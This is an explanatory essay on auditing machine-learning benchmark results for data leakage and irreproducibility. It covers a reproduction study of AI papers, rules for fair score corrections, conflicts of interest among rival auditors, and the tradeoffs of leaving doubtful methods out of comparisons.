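Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the others.

| What the original team shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or gave no result |
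|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The difference between 86% and 33% is large, but the sample is small. A two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the difference could be due to chance. Teams that share code may also work more carefully in other ways.

Poorly documented data was a bigger obstacle to reproducing papers than poorly documented code, which mattered little as long as people could read it. In five papers, the dataset online did not match the one described, and four did not explain how the data had been split. None of these papers could be reproduced. Leaks are also harder to look for when a paper does not describe the split.

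A reproduced result can still contain a leak, so shared code helps with finding leaks mainly by letting others inspect and correct it. *In the AI science boom, beware* (Moseley, 2024) gives an example from research on predicting a molecule's role in the body's chemistry. Three teams had used a dataset in which more than 1,700 of 6,648 entries appeared more than once. Removing the duplicates lowered the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.82. Moseley's group could measure this drop only because two of the three teams had shared everything needed to rerun their work.

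Many teams still don't share their code. Only 19 of the 101 papers on software faults linked to theirs. Of the 67 papers with links, 24 had at least one broken link.

### Rules for a fair correction

If a leak affected training, the auditor must retrain the model. Otherwise the new score may understate what the method can do, as MAGNN's 71.49% probably does. Leaks that exist only during the test, like those in SWE-bench, don't require retraining.

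The correction must also cover every method that shares the faulty code or data. Otherwise the table mixes leaky and corrected scores, which can happen even after a clean test set exists. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions about microscope images of tissue. The developers of one model, SlideChat, acknowledged that their training data overlapped with the test, so they made a filtered version of the test and reported a score of 60.1% on it. The developers of at least four later models, including WSI-LLaVA and CPath-Omni, reported scores on the old version without mentioning the overlap, so those scores can't be compared fairly with SlideChat's 60.1%.

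Every method then needs the same opportunity for tuning. Settings that worked best with a leak may be poor choices without it, so keeping them can penalise the methods that relied most on the leak. This may have worsened the results of GloGNN and H2GCN on the filtered chameleon data. Tuning only the baseline would be just as unfair.

Auditors should print the reported and corrected scores side by side, along with the reproduced score if it differs. Readers can then see how much the correction matters and recognise the old number when they meet it elsewhere. Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *CountTRuCoLa*, did this for two competitors of their own method, which predicts future events from dated records of past ones. On one dataset, their method scored 45.0. The competitor DiMNet had a reported score of 45.7 but scored only 41.4 when they ran its code, and they could not find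 out why, so which method ranks higher depends on which DiMNet score a reader trusts.

Listing corrections in order helps when there are several. The main score in *OncoTraj*, 0.680, went through three corrections that did not all move it in the same direction, and the final number alone would not show how sensitive the result is to such choices. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a similar record for public leaderboards, which would include the results of audits and leak checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset if one exists.

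A correction should name the exact version of the code and data, because the same command can give different results after an update. DeepChem, a software library for chemistry, repaired faults in its versions of three standard datasets of molecules, including wrong electric charges on some nitrogen atoms. These were data errors, not leaks. But many published models rely on the library's default loading commands, and their papers may not describe how the data was prepared. Scores from before and after the repair may therefore come from different inputs, even if both papers name the same dataset.

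Finally, auditors should contact the original team before publishing. The developers may know about a missing setting or a wrong file, and they can correct their own paper, as the DisDis team did. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff in which the share of reproducible papers rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors. Gundersen's team chose not to contact anyone because they think a paper's documentation should be sufficient. That is reasonable for a test of documentation, but an audit that ranks methods should not penalize a method because its instructions omit a detail.

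Contact also makes a published correction more likely. Moseley advises journals against retracting every paper with such an error, because this would punish the teams whose openness let others find it. He suggests allowing corrections from teams that shared their data and code, and reserving retraction for badly flawed studies that others can't check.

### Cost, mistakes and rival auditors

Following these rules takes a lot of work. In the replication study, 40 hours per paper was enough to finish all the experiments for only 3 of 22 papers, and time ran out on 12. Correcting a comparison of ten methods could take months and a great deal of computing. Auditors can reduce the work by starting with the baselines that a paper's main claim depends on, and by running the quick checks before retraining anything. If they can't complete a full correction, they can still report that a score is unreliable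 without offering a new ranking.

Auditors make mistakes too. Gundersen and colleagues admit that their code may contain bugs and that they may have misunderstood some methods. An error in a rerun can make a good method look bad, as may have happened to PHGT. The best protection is to treat the audit like any other result and release its code. Kapoor and Narayanan had a colleague, Matthew Sun, review their code before publication, and he suggested corrections.

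Auditors with a competing method have a reason to find faults in other methods. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because few other people know the code well enough or want to spend months on it. Auditors can limit the damage by reporting the effect of bugs separately from effects that depend on their own choices, as Hidasi and Czapp did for GRU4Rec. Readers can then accept the findings about bugs even if they doubt the others.

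Kapoor and Narayanan recommend having an impartial third party run the tests on secret data where possible. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but the third party can also make errors. Seven of the 22 reviews in their survey found problems in research that used standard datasets.

### Leaving methods out

Researchers can also exclude a doubtful method instead of correcting it. Gastinger and colleagues compared their method with 11 earlier ones and two simple baselines. They left out 20 others and gave a reason for each exclusion.

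| Main reason | Methods left out |
|---|---|
| No code available | 8 |
| No results under the chosen rule for handling several correct answers | 3 |
| Code that runs only in a different forecasting setup | 3 |
| Different versions of the datasets | 3 |
| A different task | 1 |
| Unclear scoring, and code that would not run | 1 |
| A scoring rule that inflates results, and incomplete code | 1 |

None of these reasons is a leak, although the inflated scoring rule has a similar effect. The rule gives the right answer the best possible rank whenever candidates are tied. If a model gave 100 candidates the same score, the right one would count as first.

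Excluding methods takes little work and keeps unreliable numbers out of the table, but it also narrows the conclusion. The comparison shows how the new method ranks among those tested, and any of the 20 others might be better. Some of them could probably have been rerun on the right data, as Gastinger and colleagues did with DiMNet. If exclusion became routine, a team could also avoid an unfavourable comparison by withholding its code. The reasons for exclusion therefore need to be public, and a claim to be the best method should cover only the methods tested.

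The case for exclusion is stronger when the leak is in the dataset itself, because a repaired dataset may still contain unnoticed leaks. *PaMIR* accepted 19 datasets and rejected seven rather than patching them. Three of the rejected datasets also belong to a collection of 12 used in other research on loan defaults. Excluding them protects comparisons on the new benchmark but does not correct the scores already published on them.
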